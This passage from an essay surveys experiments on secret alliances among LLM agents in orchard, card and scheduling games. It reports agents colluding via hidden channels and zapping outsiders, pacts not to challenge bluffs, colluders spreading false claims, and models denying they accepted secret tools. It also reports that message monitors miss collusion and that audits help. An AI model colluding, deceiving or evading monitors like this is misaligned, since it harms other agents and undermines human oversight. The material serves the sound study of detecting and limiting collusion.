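| Tool | Allies before | Allies after | Outsiders before | Outsiders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret channel | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.54 | 0.32 |
| Secret hints | 6.35 | 6.61 | 6.19 | 0.06 |

The outsiders lost almost everything, while any gains for the allies were indistinguishable from chance. The four agents' combined score fell by about half in both cases. In runs without secret tools, the outsiders' scores barely changed over the same games.

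The allies with a secret channel spent about 65% of their actions on zapping both before and after the alliance, so they did not become more aggressive overall. They probably directed more of their attacks at the outsiders, who had done most of the river cleaning. The outsiders' share of actions spent on cleaning fell from 31% to 0.6%, while the allies' share rose only from 3% to 4%. With so little cleaning, the allies probably had fewer apples to collect. Removing honest members from a fishery leaves more for the rest, but in this orchard it also removed the agents who maintained the resource.

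An alliance helped much more in the card game. Only the next player can challenge a suspected bluff, so a partner who stays silent is valuable. With the secret channel, the allies' rate of challenging fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8. About three quarters of their secret messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Nobody had told the agents to make these promises, although the invitation to the partner may have suggested the idea.

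All of these games used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models might avoid disabling the cleaners, because that would hurt the alliance too, and instead leave the outsiders just enough apples to make cleaning worthwhile. This would be better for the orchard but harder to notice.

### Measuring collusion by what the group loses

An observer of the orchard could see the harm in the scores, but in many tasks it is less clear how well the group should have done. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion against the best result the group could have reached. If F adds up all members' rewards, x* is the best joint choice and x is what the agents actually chose, the group's loss is

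F(x*) − F(x).

A loss can also come from incompetence, so they use a second measure to see who benefited. For each agent, they calculate how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average minus the allies' average. If the outsiders could each have gained 3 more points and the allies only 1, the advantage is 2.

Both measures can miss exploitation in the five-boat fishery. Suppose two allied boats take 15 fish each and the other three cut their catch to about 6.7 each. The total is still 50, so the group has lost nothing. If the boats are patient, none of them could do better by changing only its own catch, because taking more would collapse the lake. The coalition's advantage is therefore also zero, although each ally catches more than twice as much as each of the other boats. A group should also compare its members' shares.

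Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models on cooperative tasks, in which agents plan together and then each choose what to do. The agents scheduled hospital patients, assigned software tasks or arranged meetings. Two of the agents shared a secret channel. In one version, nobody asked these two to collude, while in the other, they were instructed to maximise their own combined reward. A language model also read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

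| | No request to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher for collusion | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The finding that models collude without being asked is uncertain. It comes from comparing pairs that had a secret channel with groups that had none. If the channel made no difference, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show an advantage about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, so some of the advantage may have come from better planning rather than secrecy. The result is much stronger for pairs instructed to favour themselves.

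The agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. Across models, the correlation between the coalition's advantage and the score for its messages was slightly negative in both versions. Some agents planned to collude but then often chose cooperative actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call collusion on paper. A monitor that reads only the messages would accuse these agents and miss others that gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages.

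Hostile-sounding instructions don't necessarily make a coalition more effective. In a test with Kimi-K2, two colluding agents gained a larger advantage when simply instructed to maximise their joint reward than when encouraged to deceive and manipulate. When colluders tried to persuade the others, presenting a bad choice as helpful advice worked most reliably. Claiming authority or calling in favours sometimes backfired because both colluders then went for the same task.

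A coalition's power also depended on its members' jobs. In the hospital setting, one agent controlled the supplies that every department needed. Pairs that included this agent achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments. A group that wants to prevent hostile alliances should therefore watch such members most closely, along with anyone who keeps its records or counts its votes.

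### Would such an alliance last?

In one common definition from game theory, a coalition is stable if no set of agents could all do better by leaving their current arrangement to form a new one. Stability is hard to achieve when a majority can exclude everyone else. Suppose three of the five boats agree to expel the other two and share the sustainable catch of 50 fish equally, which gives them 16.7 each. Before the vote, the two intended victims can offer 20 fish to one of the three boats to change sides, and keep 15 each. All three members of the new majority do better than under the first plan. But the two boats now left out can make a similar offer to break up the new majority, and the process can repeat.

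This instability could help victims, because a hostile majority can always lose a member to a better offer. It can also break up a resistance coalition, as the leader's bribes did in Cason and Mui's experiments. Coalitions therefore need something besides immediate gain to hold them together, such as a contract, a reputation or the expectation of meeting again.

The secret alliances provide little evidence about stability in this sense because no outsider could offer an ally a better deal. The allies in the card game did mostly refrain from challenging for the remaining 31 games, and models that received the same neutral offer ten times gave the same answer every time. In the orchard, an ally had little to gain from the alliance, but leaving would have exposed it to its partner's attacks. Nakamura and colleagues chose the members of each coalition, so their experiments don't test stability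 either.

### What separates resistance from a hostile alliance

To tell whether an alliance is hostile, it helps to ask if it shows its evidence, hears the accused, and punishes only what someone has done. Secrecy alone does not make an alliance hostile, since the students who resisted a leader together also relied on private messages. A coalition's claim to oppose free-riding does not help to settle the question, since the manipulator in Village Commons made that claim to everyone.

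**Open evidence.** Several experiments support this criterion. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the secret channel and checking claims before acting on them each significantly reduced collusion. In another of their tests, with GPT-4.1-mini, colluding agents falsely claimed that a colleague was away all week. The more colluders repeated the claim, the more the others believed it. When each colluder spread a different lie, fewer agents believed the lies in networks where agents could easily check with one another. Several matching accusations may therefore come from one coordinated group, and a record is better evidence than another witness. A coalition can publish such a record while keeping its members' votes anonymous.

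Records also make it harder to deny an alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had accepted a neutrally worded tool whether they had accepted it. When an observer could see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, GPT-5.5 denied it in 47% of cases if there was no penalty, and Claude Opus 5 never denied it. When the observer could check the record, denials almost disappeared. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting most of the fair tools, so a false denial does not prove that an agent was colluding.

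None of these experiments tests a right of reply on its own. Requiring evidence and a warning made the voters in Rehm's experiment less willing to expel an innocent peer, but the accused never got to respond. To test it properly, researchers would make the same accusation against guilty and innocent agents and let only half of them answer before the vote.

Letting the accused reply could also help a manipulator. In the published debate from Zaman and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 argued against a true claim so effectively that a Claude model assigned to defend it conceded. A manipulator with the same skill could persuade the group to drop a justified accusation, or persuade an honest member to confess. The accused should probably be able to correct the record or explain an accident, but the group should decide based on what it can check, not on who argued better.

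Human groups in the public goods experiments partly tested penalties tied to conduct when they voted to allow fines only on low contributors, but they did not face a hostile coalition trying to get around the rule.

The secret alliances in the card game had no such rule. One ally proposed targeting Lily because "she has not been a threat so far." Good behaviour could not have protected her, just as it could not protect the weakest player from the thieves in the Junior High Game. By contrast, a coalition that punishes conduct can tell its target what to change, and it stops punishing the target once they have changed it.

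The rule must also apply to whoever proposed it. In Village Commons, the organiser called for punishing free-riders while breaking its own pledge, and two other agents used their inspections on the one agent that had openly promised less. If they had compared the organiser's pledge with its contribution, they would have found the 5 missing tokens in the first round.
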